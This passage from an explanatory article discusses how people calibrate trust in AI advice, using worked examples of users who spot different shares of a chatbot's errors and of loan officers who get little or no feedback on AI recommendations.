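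Withholding doubtful answers can help even users who don't spot errors. In the earlier example, Ruth spots 60% of a chatbot's errors and Daniel spots 20%. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, Daniel follows 16 wrong answers in every 100 and Ruth follows 8. If it withheld half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, Daniel would follow 8 and Ruth 4, so the reduction would be twice as large for Daniel. He would still need help with the questions the chatbot didn't answer, because he gets only 40% right on his own.

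### When the right answer comes late or never

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment learned within seconds whether they were right. Wolczynski and colleagues gave no feedback, because in many jobs where people use AI advice, feedback arrives late or never. Doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

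Sometimes a decision prevents people from learning whether the advice behind it was right. If Ruth accepts an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan, she never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. She does eventually learn whether the loans she approved were repaid. She can therefore learn from experience to distrust the system's approvals, but she can't find out which of its refusals were wrong.

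People also learn slowly from feedback when errors are rare. Someone who consults a chatbot on six puzzles has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong answer if the chatbot is wrong half the time, as Shaw and Nave's was. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is only 26%, so most users would finish with no reason to doubt it.

An employer could give staff feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into their new ones. Ruth's bank might include some past applications in her daily work and tell her straight away whether she was right to accept the system's recommendation. But the bank knows the outcomes only for people it lent to, so it could not tell her whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.
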